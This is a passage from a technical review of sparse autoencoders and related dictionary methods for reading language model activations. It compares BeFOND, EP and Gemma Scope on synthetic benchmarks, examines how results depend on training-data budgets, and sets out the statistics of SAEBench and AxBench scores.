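BeFOND's score is also notable because the theory doesn't guarantee recovery in this setting. Dalili and Mahdavi assume that fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features are active at once, where μ is the largest overlap between any two of them. With an overlap of 0.15, at most three features can be active, but the average sample in SynthSAEBench has 34.

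### Scores during training

Vafaii and colleagues also measured how quickly BeFOND learned, using separately tuned settings. After 1,000 updates, or about 2 million samples, it had an MCC of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.28 on rare features. Unmodified BatchTopK needed 200 million samples to reach similar scores. When the researchers kept BeFOND's way of finding active latents but replaced its learning rule with ordinary gradient descent, the modified version still hadn't reached those scores after 100,000 updates.

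Even BeFOND needed far more than 2 million samples to detect the rare features well, although each of the rarest had occurred about 1,000 times by that point. The full runs used about a hundred times as many samples and ended with an F1 of 0.95 on the rare features.

Vafaii and colleagues plot the scores of BeFOND and the unmodified autoencoders throughout training, but these curves don't show the smallest number of samples an autoencoder needs. The autoencoders' learning-rate schedules were designed for the full 200 million samples. A run planned for 10 million would lower its learning rate sooner and might score better at that point. The curves also come from a single seed, and the plot's horizontal scale changes at 10 million and 50 million samples. A score that improved at a constant rate would look five times steeper after each change, so it is hard to see where learning slows down.

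BeFOND may also suit this generator unusually well. Its latents are either on or off, so they can't represent how strongly a feature is present. That hardly matters in these experiments, because Vafaii and colleagues switched off the link between a child's strength and its parent's, and the remaining variation in strength is usually 10% to 15% of a feature's average. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary much more, F1 fell for every version of the autoencoder they tested. They didn't test BeFOND, which came later.

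### What the generator leaves out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails when every feature is a single direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is plausible, but the generator might be harder than a real model in other ways. For example, it chooses directions without regard to which features occur together, whereas a trained network might keep the directions of such features further apart to reduce interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of overlap and correlation.

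Success on the benchmark is even weaker evidence, since real activations may contain structure that the generator doesn't model, such as features with several dimensions. The ring of months in Mistral-7B is one of these. For such features, the number of latents that can be active at once can matter more than the number of samples. For a feature with 16 dimensions and an error of 10%, Dalili and Mahdavi's lower bound on the number of latents is proportional to 10 if eight can be active, 1,000 if four can, and 10 million if only two can. These aren't estimates of dictionary size, because the constants are unknown and differ between the three cases. However, more data would not remove the need for extra latents.

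Synthetic data can also be used to test the benchmarks that researchers use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares a perfect dictionary, made from 4,096 of the true directions, with 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench. It also includes damaged dictionaries, with random weights or shuffled decoder directions. A reliable benchmark should rank the perfect dictionary first and the damaged ones last.

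### From synthetic data to a language model

Rumbelow's colour test, in which EP never gave yellow its own region, falls between synthetic and real data, because Rumbelow controlled the prompts but the activations came from a language model. A small synthetic version shows that EP can fail this way even if yellow has its own direction. Suppose a final "red" adds (1, 0, 0), a final "blue" adds (0, 1, 0), and yellow in the background adds (0, 0, 0.5). Without EP's centring step, the cosine distance is 0.11 between red with yellow and red alone, but 0.8 between red with yellow and blue with yellow. Any threshold loose enough to put the two yellow activations in one region also lets in red or blue without yellow, so EP can't give yellow its own region, however many samples it receives.

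Some evidence suggests that BeFOND's advantage carries over to a language model. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND dictionaries of 524,288 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of 113 labelled classification tasks, they chose one latent and fitted a classifier to its values. BeFOND matched the average accuracy of the best Gemma Scope dictionary of that size after about 6 million training tokens, whereas Gemma Scope was trained on 8 billion. After 50 million tokens, BeFOND reached 78.9%, against 77.4% for Gemma Scope.

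However, a Matryoshka autoencoder trained on the same 50 million tokens also reached 77.4%, with a similar number of active latents to Gemma Scope. On this measure, an ordinary autoencoder could do as well as Gemma Scope with 160 times fewer tokens, so much of the reduction in tokens doesn't depend on BeFOND. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens, not counting the time to run the language model.

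The token counts for BeFOND and Matryoshka also leave out a preparatory step. Before training, Vafaii and colleagues rescaled the activations to vary equally in every direction, using statistics estimated from 500 million tokens. A much smaller sample would probably have given nearly the same rescaling, but the dictionaries as trained depended on far more than the 6 million or 50 million tokens counted.

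## Experiments that vary the training budget

The most direct way to find out how much text a sparse autoencoder needs is to train it several times on different amounts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* does this using activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, collected as each model processed web text. It trains ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compares the results with autoencoders trained on 500 million.

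The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents (only the larger size for Qwen3-8B), and each version had two or six sparsity settings, for a total of 60 configurations. The researchers also tried two ways of choosing the activations for the smaller budgets, so they trained 420 autoencoders. The results here are for randomly chosen activations, except in the part on diverse activations below.

### Reconstruction and single-latent detection

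The researchers scored every autoencoder with SAEBench, a standard set of tests that includes the reconstruction score Dalili and Mahdavi used. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and 80 active per token, the score was 97.9% after 5 million tokens, 98.5% after both 25 million and 50 million, and 98.7% after 500 million. The shortfall from 100% measures the remaining damage to the model's predictions. Compared with the damage after 500 million tokens, it was about 60% greater after 5 million (2.1% against 1.3%) and about 15% greater after 50 million.

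SAEBench measures detection with labelled texts, for tasks such as identifying a news story's topic or the profession of the person described. It averages each latent's value over the tokens of a text, then picks the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative training texts. It fits a classifier to that latent alone and reports the accuracy on other texts. Its selection rule favours latents with large values. If one latent averages 10 on positive texts and 8 on negative texts with a lot of overlap, and another averages 1 and 0 with no overlap, SAEBench picks the first, although the second is the better detector.

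| Dictionary | Active latents per token | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU, 16,384 latents, weakest penalty | about 1,300 | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU, 16,384 latents, strongest penalty | about 84 | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | about 80 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU, 65,536 latents | about 175 | 0.723 | 0.691 | 0.671 | 0.624 |

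Only three of the 12 ReLU configurations on Gemma-2-2B improved at every step, so the steady improvement in the first row isn't typical. The dictionary in that row is also barely sparse, with about 1,300 latents active for an activation of 2,304 numbers. With the strongest penalty, nearly all the improvement came after 50 million tokens. Averaged over the 12 configurations, autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens were 1.8 percentage points more accurate than those trained on 5 million and 0.4 points more accurate than those trained on 50 million.

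The study reports one run per configuration and budget. The BatchTopK row rises and falls by more than 5 points between neighbouring budgets, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The last row falls by 10 points, so more training text doesn't always give better single-latent detectors. The latents may have split into more specific ones, but the study did not test this.

Rumbelow ran the same test on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B without an autoencoder. One coordinate of the raw activation gave an accuracy of 0.652, and a classifier that used all the coordinates gave 0.959. Single latents trained on 5 million tokens, the smallest budget, scored between 0.73 and 0.81, much better than a single coordinate. No budget came close to the full activation. EP scored only 0.661 when it used the fraction of a text's tokens that fell in one region of a 5,129-region dictionary. However, EP can also score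 a text by its similarity to a region, which retains more information than the fraction does.

If an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens is good enough, most of EP's saving in tokens disappears, and so does most of the 99% that ITDA is said to save. EP's dictionary of 5,796 regions took about 3.6 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope used but not many fewer than 5 million. The study doesn't show at what budget accuracy breaks down, because 5 million tokens was the smallest it tested. It also didn't test the 500 concepts on which Rumbelow compared EP with Gemma Scope.

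### Measures that don't improve with more text

The other SAEBench measures cover absorption, descriptions and interventions on the model. The table gives the average change on Gemma-2-2B when the budget rose from 5 million to 500 million tokens. An asterisk marks p < 0.05 in a paired t-test across configurations.

| Measure (higher is better) | What it tests | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
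| Reconstruction | Whether the model predicts text as well from rebuilt activations | +0.005* | +0.007* |
| Single-latent probing | Whether one latent detects a labelled concept | +0.018* | −0.022 |
| One minus absorption | Whether a concept's main latent is active when it should be | −0.098* | −0.032 |
| AutoInterp | Whether a description predicts when a latent is active | +0.020* | +0.032* |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue | +0.007 | −0.055 |
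| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's latents affects only that class | +0.001* | −0.023 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone | +0.016 | +0.024* |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one domain only | +0.009 | +0.060 |

The test used 12 ReLU configurations but only four BatchTopK ones, so finding no significant difference for BatchTopK is weak evidence that the budgets are equivalent. The test also treated the configurations as independent, though they share a language model and a source of text.

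Absorption in ReLU autoencoders got worse with more training text. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, it was higher after 500 million tokens than after 5 million in all 24 configurations. In one Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 65,536 latents, it rose from 12% to 28%. This may be because absorption requires a specific latent that can replace the general one, and specific latents may take longer to form. The replacement then lowers the ReLU penalty, as in the earlier example of "short" and words that begin with S.

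In Matryoshka autoencoders, by contrast, absorption fell between 5 million and 500 million training tokens in nine of ten configurations. In one configuration on Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Whether more text reduces absorption therefore depends on the type of autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders may improve because their loss favours general latents.

More text also made some interventions less effective. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Qwen3-8B with 160 latents active, the score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.273 to −0.012, so removing latents no longer helped. Unlearning scores varied too much between configurations to show a clear trend.

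### Matching latents with the full-budget dictionary

Two autoencoders can score similarly without learning the same latents, so the researchers matched each small-budget dictionary with the corresponding 500-million-token dictionary. As in the MCC, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one to maximise the total similarity. Paulo and Belrose found that this algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours.

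The researchers ran the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. If both runs match a latent to the same reference latent, that reference latent is its counterpart. The latent counts as shared if both similarities also exceed 0.7, the rule Paulo and Belrose used.

| Model and version | Counterpart, 5M | Counterpart, 50M | Shared, 5M | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
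| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76.2% | 85.3% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 66.6% | 83.5% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 69.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66.1% | 84.7% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 73.9% | 79.9% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47.2% | 69.4% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The share of shared latents rose at every step for every model, unlike the SAEBench scores. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, it was still rising steeply between 25 and 50 million tokens, when reconstruction had almost stopped improving.

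The cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. This is a loose definition of "the same direction", although it is far stricter than chance, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Paulo and Belrose adopted the threshold for dictionaries in which similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so the exact cut-off mattered less. It matters a lot here, because for BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B after 50 million tokens, 73% of latents were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

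A small-budget latent can have quite a different meaning from its counterpart when their similarity is below the threshold. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-budget latent responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B after 5 million tokens, the similarity between matched decoder vectors averaged only 0.45.

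Gerasimov and colleagues offer a reason why reconstruction can converge before the dictionary does. They removed latents from their GPT-2 dictionaries and measured the damage. Removing stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, did much more harm than removing four times as many unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and the stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger unstable group still had more activations in total. A small training budget may therefore be enough to learn the latents that reconstruction depends on, while the rest of the dictionary continues to change.

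### Starting weights, training steps and the source of the tokens

Some of the agreement between dictionaries may come from shared starting weights. The study lists three matched pairs of latents from Gemma-2-2B by index: 2782 with 2782, 1507 with 1507, and 411 with 2629. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so if two runs start from different random weights, a latent should match the one with the same index about once in 16,384 cases, or less often in a wider dictionary. Two of the three pairs share an index, which strongly suggests that the runs had the same starting weights, although the study doesn't state the random seeds.

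Shared starting weights would make the counterpart figures hard to interpret. If two latents start from the same vector and each stays slightly similar to it, a similarity of 0.1 between them could be enough to make them each other's best match in both the encoder and the decoder. One of the same-numbered pairs had a similarity below 0.2 and different descriptions, so it may be an example.

A latent that is inactive throughout both runs would also keep its starting weights and count as a perfect match. This could raise the ReLU figures in particular, because the BatchTopK autoencoders had an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents. The study doesn't report how many of the shared latents were inactive.

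It's also unclear whether the smaller budgets meant less training. The study says that the number of steps was the same for every budget and that each activation was used only once. These claims can't both be true. With batches of 2,048, 500 million activations provide about 244,000 steps and 5 million provide about 2,400, so running 244,000 steps on 5 million activations would use each one about 100 times.

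The number of active latents suggests that the small runs weren't simply cut off after 2,400 steps. The sparsity penalty was supposed to increase over the first 5,000 steps, so at step 2,400 it would have been at only about half strength, and many more latents should have been active. But the ReLU autoencoder with the strongest penalty on Gemma-2-2B had nearly the same number of active latents after 5 million tokens (83.4) as after 500 million (84.0). Either the small runs had more steps or the researchers shortened the penalty's build-up.

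How to interpret the low recovery figures depends on how many training steps the small runs had. If the small runs had few steps, their latents may not have had time to converge, and several passes over the same 5 million activations might recover many more latents. If they had as many steps as the large runs, the missing latents are better evidence that 5 million tokens contain too little information.

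The researchers got the 5 million tokens by running the language model over the full 500-million-token stream and keeping a random 1% of the activations from each part. With passages of 1,024 tokens, they sampled about ten tokens from each of roughly 488,000 passages. A researcher who instead stops after 5 million tokens gets all the tokens from only about 4,900 passages.

Suppose a concept occurs in one passage in 10,000 and covers 20 tokens of that passage. Both samples contain about ten such tokens on average. The sample from the long stream almost certainly contains at least one, but the short text has a 61% chance of containing none. The experiment therefore shows what an autoencoder can learn from 5 million activations spread across a long stream. That could be considerably more than it learns from 5 million consecutive ones.

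The long stream also removes most of the saving in compute, because the language model still has to process all 500 million tokens. A short text would save far more, but the study did not test whether the result would be as good.

### How far full-budget runs agree

The highest shared fraction one could expect is probably well below 100%, so 28.9% is not as low as it seems. The study has no second 500-million-token run to compare with the first. Other studies have measured agreement between full-budget runs, but in different settings.

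Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% comes from Pythia-160M, which is also one of the models in the budget experiment. If two full BatchTopK runs on Gemma-2-2B shared that many latents, the 28.9% recovered by the dictionary trained on 50 million tokens would be about two thirds of what a full rerun would recover. But Paulo and Belrose varied the starting weights on the same data, whereas the budget experiment varied the data and probably kept the starting weights fixed. Two full runs from the same starting weights might agree much more closely, and 28.9% would then be a smaller fraction of the maximum.

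Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK, and less overlap when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active. The higher ReLU figures in the budget experiment therefore don't necessarily mean that ReLU autoencoders learn from less data. Longer training also increased the overlap, which is consistent with the rise between 5 and 50 million tokens. But when Paulo and Belrose compared nine full runs, about 35% of the latents in an average run appeared in none of the other eight.

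Gerasimov and colleagues found a mean reappearance probability of 0.75 on GPT-2, a more optimistic result, partly because their matching rule is looser. They also allowed several latents to match the same one, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, so an average across the dictionary is a poor guide to whether a particular latent would reappear in another run.

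Some features reappear even when the training text changes. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five kinds of text, with each text represented by a single vector from a model. Pairs of the resulting dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features. For PCA, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. The overlap between dictionaries could come from features that are common in both kinds of text, as their theory predicts.

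Rumbelow tested the stability of EP by building five dictionaries from the Pile at each of three thresholds, with the text in a different order each time. The Hungarian algorithm paired the regions by the cosine similarity of their average directions. Regions with many closely grouped members were the most stable. Rumbelow ranks them by

D = log₁₀(n c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the region's coherence. A region with 100 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores 1.91, and one with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.3 scores 1.95, so the second region's size makes up for its spread. The fifth of regions with the highest D had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their matches, depending on the threshold, and the lowest fifth had 0.59 to 0.62. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68. A researcher can compute D from a single dictionary, whereas the reappearance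 probability of a latent requires training several autoencoders.

These similarities don't show that EP is more stable than a sparse autoencoder. Rumbelow does not report the share of regions above 0.7, and changing the order of the text is different from changing the starting weights. EP's construction also makes some similarity likely. If two dictionaries have processed the same activation, each has an exemplar within the threshold distance of it. Those two exemplars can't be far apart, even if the boundaries between regions are arbitrary, whereas sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee.

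### Choosing diverse activations

If a small budget is enough for some purposes, carefully chosen activations might be better than random ones. The budget experiment compared random choice with farthest-point selection, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already chosen. For example, if it starts at 0 and chooses from the numbers 1, 2 and 10, it picks 10 and then 2.

This method tends to select long activations. With a budget of 5 million tokens, the activations it selected were on average 29% longer than those in the whole stream for Gemma-2-2B and 34% longer for Qwen3-8B. Random selection left the average length unchanged. The bias decreased with larger budgets because the method then has to include more ordinary activations as well.

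Farthest-point selection gave worse reconstruction than random choice, but its AutoInterp scores were higher in 79% of comparisons across all models and versions. The table gives the average differences on Gemma-2-2B, with asterisks marking p < 0.05, as before.

| Farthest-point minus random | 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ReLU | −0.020* | −0.010* | −0.007* |
| Reconstruction, BatchTopK | −0.023* | −0.009* | −0.005* |
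| AutoInterp, ReLU | +0.006* | +0.014* | +0.010* |
| AutoInterp, BatchTopK | +0.026 | +0.027* | +0.025* |
| Spurious correlation removal, ReLU | −0.064* | −0.050* | −0.037* |
| Spurious correlation removal, BatchTopK | −0.090* | −0.067* | −0.084 |

The gain in AutoInterp may come from sparsity rather than from the diversity of the activations. Autoencoders trained on diverse activations had fewer active latents on ordinary text, and sparser dictionaries usually have higher AutoInterp scores. A BatchTopK dictionary meant to have 160 active latents had only 116 after training on 50 million diverse activations, probably because its threshold suited longer activations. With random activations and the same budget, the score was 0.778 with 160 active latents and 0.835 with 80. Interpolating between these gives about 0.81 for 116 latents, and the dictionary trained on diverse activations scored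 0.811. For the wider dictionary, the same calculation gives 0.810, and the actual score was also 0.811.

Sparsity can't explain the results at 5 million tokens. Interpolation predicts an AutoInterp score of 0.80 and a reconstruction score of 98.1% for the narrower dictionary, but farthest-point selection gave 0.77 and 96.4%. With so few activations, training mostly on unusual ones seems to leave the autoencoder with too few examples of common features.

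EP also favors activations that are far from those it has already stored. It doesn't favor long activations, though, and ordinary ones still contribute to the average directions of its regions.

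## Detection accuracy on a benchmark of 500 named concepts

Rumbelow tested EP on AxBench, a public benchmark of 500 concepts. AxBench also has published scores for supervised methods and sparse autoencoders, so the methods can be compared on both accuracy and the amount of data they used.

A language model wrote 144 training texts and 72 test texts for each concept. Half the texts in each set are positive examples. Of the 500 concepts, 358 concern ordinary prose, 107 code and 35 mathematics. The comparison with EP uses activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

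### What each method does with the labels

Some methods fit a new detector to the training texts. DiffMean is the difference in means described earlier, and a linear probe is a linear classifier on the activations. ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept, which can both detect the concept and steer the model towards it. Bag of words fits a classifier to how often each word appears in a text, without using the model. PCA and LAT use only the positive texts. LAT is a variant of PCA that works on differences between pairs of activations.

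Prompting needs no labelled texts, since a language model reads the description of the concept and judges whether a text matches it.

EP and the sparse autoencoder already have a dictionary, so they use the training texts to choose an entry. EP takes the region with the highest AUROC on those 144 texts, then scores each test text by the cosine similarity between the text's tokens and the region's average direction. The autoencoder comes from Gemma Scope and has 16,384 latents. It appears twice in the table because AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept has a paired latent. One row uses that latent, and the other uses the latent in the whole dictionary with the highest AUROC on the training texts.

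Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* is the source of all the scores except EP's. Labels are counted in texts per concept.

| Method | AUROC | Construction tokens | Selection labels | Fitting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.965 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| DiffMean | 0.946 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| Linear probe | 0.946 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
| EP, region means | 0.937 | 3.6 million | 144 | 0 |
| Bag of words | 0.931 | 0 | 0 | 144 |
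| Prompting | 0.921 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, selected latent | 0.911 | 4 billion | 144 | 0 |
| EP, exemplars | 0.832 | 3.6 million | 144 | 0 |
| LAT | 0.809 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Sparse autoencoder, paired latent | 0.755 | 4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| PCA | 0.712 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

EP scores within 0.009 of DiffMean, although it builds its dictionary without labels. It still needs as many labels per concept as DiffMean, plus millions of tokens.

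### Sampling error of the scores

With 36 positive and 36 negative test texts, each AUROC rests on 1,296 pairs. If the pairs were independent, an AUROC of 0.937 would have a standard error of 0.007. But each text appears in 36 pairs, so one odd text affects many of them. A standard approximation that allows for this is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Here A is the AUROC, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. For A = 0.937, Q₁ is 0.881 and Q₂ is 0.907, which gives a standard error of 0.030.

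For a single concept, the uncertainty is about 0.06 either way, more than twice the difference between EP and the selected latent. A researcher therefore can't tell from 72 test texts which of the two detects that concept better. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 320 positive and 320 negative texts.

Averaging over 500 concepts reduces the standard error to 0.030/√500, or about 0.0013. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.002 if their errors are independent, and probably less here because the methods share their test texts. EP's lead of 0.026 over the selected latent is therefore far too large to be explained by the choice of test texts. Even its lead of 0.006 over bag of words is about three standard errors.

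This calculation treats the 500 concepts as fixed. The averages would also change with a new set of concepts, because some are easier to detect than others. If the true AUROC varied between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.08, an average over 500 new ones would have a standard error of nearly 0.004, and a lead of 0.006 might disappear. EP's score also comes from a single dictionary, built from text in one order.

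### The paired latent and the selected latent

The two autoencoder rows use the same dictionary, so the whole improvement from 0.755 to 0.911 comes from the 144 labels. The paired latent scores low even though the concept was taken from its own description, possibly because the description is broader than the latent. For example, a latent described as "text about debugging" might be active only on text about debugging in Python. If the benchmark's positive texts are about debugging in any language, the latent will be inactive on many of them. Absorption would also make the latent inactive on some positive texts.

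The latent's threshold makes the gaps lower its AUROC further. In the earlier example, three positive texts scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three negative texts scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an AUROC of 0.889. If a latent has the same scores but sets everything below 0.55 to zero, the third positive ties with all three negatives. Ties count half, so the AUROC falls to 7.5/9, or 0.833, even though the latent still reads the same direction. A latent that is active on 51% of the positives and none of the negatives gets an AUROC of 0.755, equal to the average for the paired latents.

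DiffMean and EP have no threshold in this test, so they can rank texts on which an autoencoder latent would output zero. Part of EP's lead over the autoencoder could come from this difference. Scoring texts with the latent's encoder output before the threshold would test this without extra data.

Little of the selected latent's improvement is due to chance. With 72 positive and 72 negative training texts, a latent whose values are noise has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.048. The best of 16,384 such latents would reach about 0.69 on the training texts but fall back to 0.5 on the test texts. The best of EP's 5,796 regions would reach about 0.68, so the autoencoder's larger dictionary gives it almost no advantage from chance. Neither method could average more than 0.9 on the test texts without entries that respond to the concepts.

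The choice of latents also matters for steering, which aims to make the model's output express a concept. On Stanford NLP's steering leaderboard, the autoencoder scores 0.191 and 0.140 at two layers of Gemma-2-9B with the paired latents, and 0.546 and 0.470 with a filter on which latents to use. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that latents come close to the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning, when a supervised pipeline selects and labels them. They present this as a partial rebuttal of AxBench's negative verdict on sparse autoencoders.

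However, the latent that best detects a concept isn't necessarily the best one for steering. Choosing latents by AUROC gives an average steering score of 0.157 across the four settings on the leaderboard, slightly below the 0.165 of the paired latents. The linear probe ranks second in detection but last in steering.

### Why EP's score rose from 0.881 to 0.937

The first version of Rumbelow's paper reported a score of 0.881 for EP, 0.030 below the selected latent. In the latest version, EP scores 0.026 above the selected latent. Both versions use a dictionary of 5,796 regions built from 3.6 million tokens, so EP didn't improve by using more text.

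One change was to the rule for choosing a region. Originally, Rumbelow chose the region whose direction had the largest difference between its average cosine similarity to positive texts and to negative texts. That rule has the same weakness as SAEBench's. The latest version chooses by AUROC on the training texts, which is much the same rule the benchmark uses to select an autoencoder latent.

The other change was the direction that represents the region.

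| Direction used for scoring | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the region's members | 0.864 | 0.937 |
| Exemplar | 0.881 | 0.832 |

The better selection rule can explain why the averages improved, but it can't easily explain why the exemplars got worse, since choosing by AUROC should raise the AUROC of either kind of direction. Some other detail of the scoring presumably changed too. The results no longer fit the explanation in the first version, where Rumbelow suggested that the first activation to arrive in a small region can be a more precise guide to the concept than the average of the region's members.

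The average of a region's members should be closer to a concept's direction than the region's exemplar is, because an exemplar is the activation of one token and contains the concept along with everything else the model represented at that point. Suppose an exemplar's cosine similarity with the concept's direction is 0.5, and the rest of the activation varies independently from member to member. Averaging 100 members shrinks the rest to a tenth of its size and raises the cosine similarity to 0.985. The regions in this dictionary have about 625 members on average. In real text the gain will be smaller, because tokens in the same region tend to share more than one property, so the rest is not independent.

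The first version also tested coarser dictionaries, which used fewer tokens. Its scores show how EP's accuracy varies with the size of the build.

| Percentile p | Regions | Construction tokens | AUROC, region means | AUROC, exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 294,912 | 0.810 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 686 | 573,440 | 0.847 | 0.869 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 1,589,248 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 3,620,864 | 0.864 | 0.881 |

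The finest dictionary took 12 times as many tokens as the coarsest and raised the score for region means by 0.054. The later changes in selection and scoring raised it by 0.073 with no more tokens. The rows don't isolate the effect of the token budget, because the threshold changes with it and a finer dictionary offers more candidates for each concept. Still, most of the improvement occurred by 573,440 tokens.

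These older results also varied with the kind of concept. At the finest setting, exemplars scored 0.896 on prose, 0.851 on mathematics and 0.841 on code.

### The factor of a thousand

EP used 3,620,864 tokens for construction and the Gemma Scope autoencoder used 4 billion, about 1,105 times as many, according to the latest version's appendix. The first version described this difference as a thousand times less compute. According to the latest version, token counts don't translate directly into computation, because EP also requires calculating distances and the autoencoder requires training an encoder and a decoder.

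In this case the correction is probably small. Running a model with about two billion parameters takes roughly two billion multiplications per token. Training an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on activations of 2,304 numbers adds about 0.2 billion, and comparing an activation with 5,796 exemplars adds about 0.013 billion. By this estimate, the ratio of computation is closer to 1,200. It would be lower for a researcher who reuses stored activations for several autoencoders.

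More seriously, the autoencoder might have needed far fewer than 4 billion tokens for this test. In Vafaii and colleagues' experiments, a Matryoshka autoencoder matched Gemma Scope on other classification tasks after 50 million tokens. If that held on AxBench, EP's data advantage would be a factor of 14. If the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* did as well, it would be 1.4. Retraining a Gemma Scope autoencoder on 3.6 million tokens and testing it on the same concepts would show whether EP does better with the same amount of data, and would take about a thousandth of the original training.

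Other differences between the two dictionaries pull in different directions:

- AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This should favour the autoencoder, since each concept is one that a person or model saw in its dictionary. EP's higher score is more impressive for that reason.
- Google DeepMind trained the autoencoder on activations from the base version of Gemma-2-2B. Rumbelow built EP's dictionary on the chat version, which is the model in the test. This probably favours EP.
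- The autoencoder's training text resembles the text that Gemma itself learned from, while EP's came from the Pile. It isn't clear which is closer to the benchmark's texts.

In this test, EP scores a text by how similar its tokens are to a region's average direction, whether or not any of them belong to the region. The boundaries between regions therefore affect the score only by determining which activations go into each average. Because EP first subtracts the overall centre of the activations, a region's average direction is roughly the difference between the mean of its members and the mean of ordinary text. This is close to a difference in means in which clustering, rather than a person, chose the positive examples, which may be why EP's score is so near DiffMean's.

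It is hard to say how much of the 0.937 depends on the clustering without a control. One could average random groups of activations, or use k-means centres, and give each the same 144 labels. The exemplars are a partial control, because each is a single activation from ordinary text. Selecting from the 5,796 exemplars was enough to reach 0.832, well above the autoencoder's paired latents.

### What bag of words says about the benchmark

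A classifier that counts words scores 0.931, higher than the selected latent and only 0.006 below EP. So for most of these concepts, the words in a text are enough to decide whether the concept is present. For example, a text about debugging is likely to contain "bug", "error" or "debug". A high score on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found something a reader couldn't get from the text. The test would hardly distinguish a dictionary with an entry for the concept from one with an entry for a few typical words.

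The comparison looks similar in the three other settings on the leaderboard, where EP has no scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Selected latent | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
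| Paired latent | 0.735 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

The selected latent scores slightly higher than bag of words in two of these settings and slightly lower in the third. Over all four settings, it averages 0.917 and bag of words averages 0.914. The paired latent does even worse on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the selected latent scores about the same on both.

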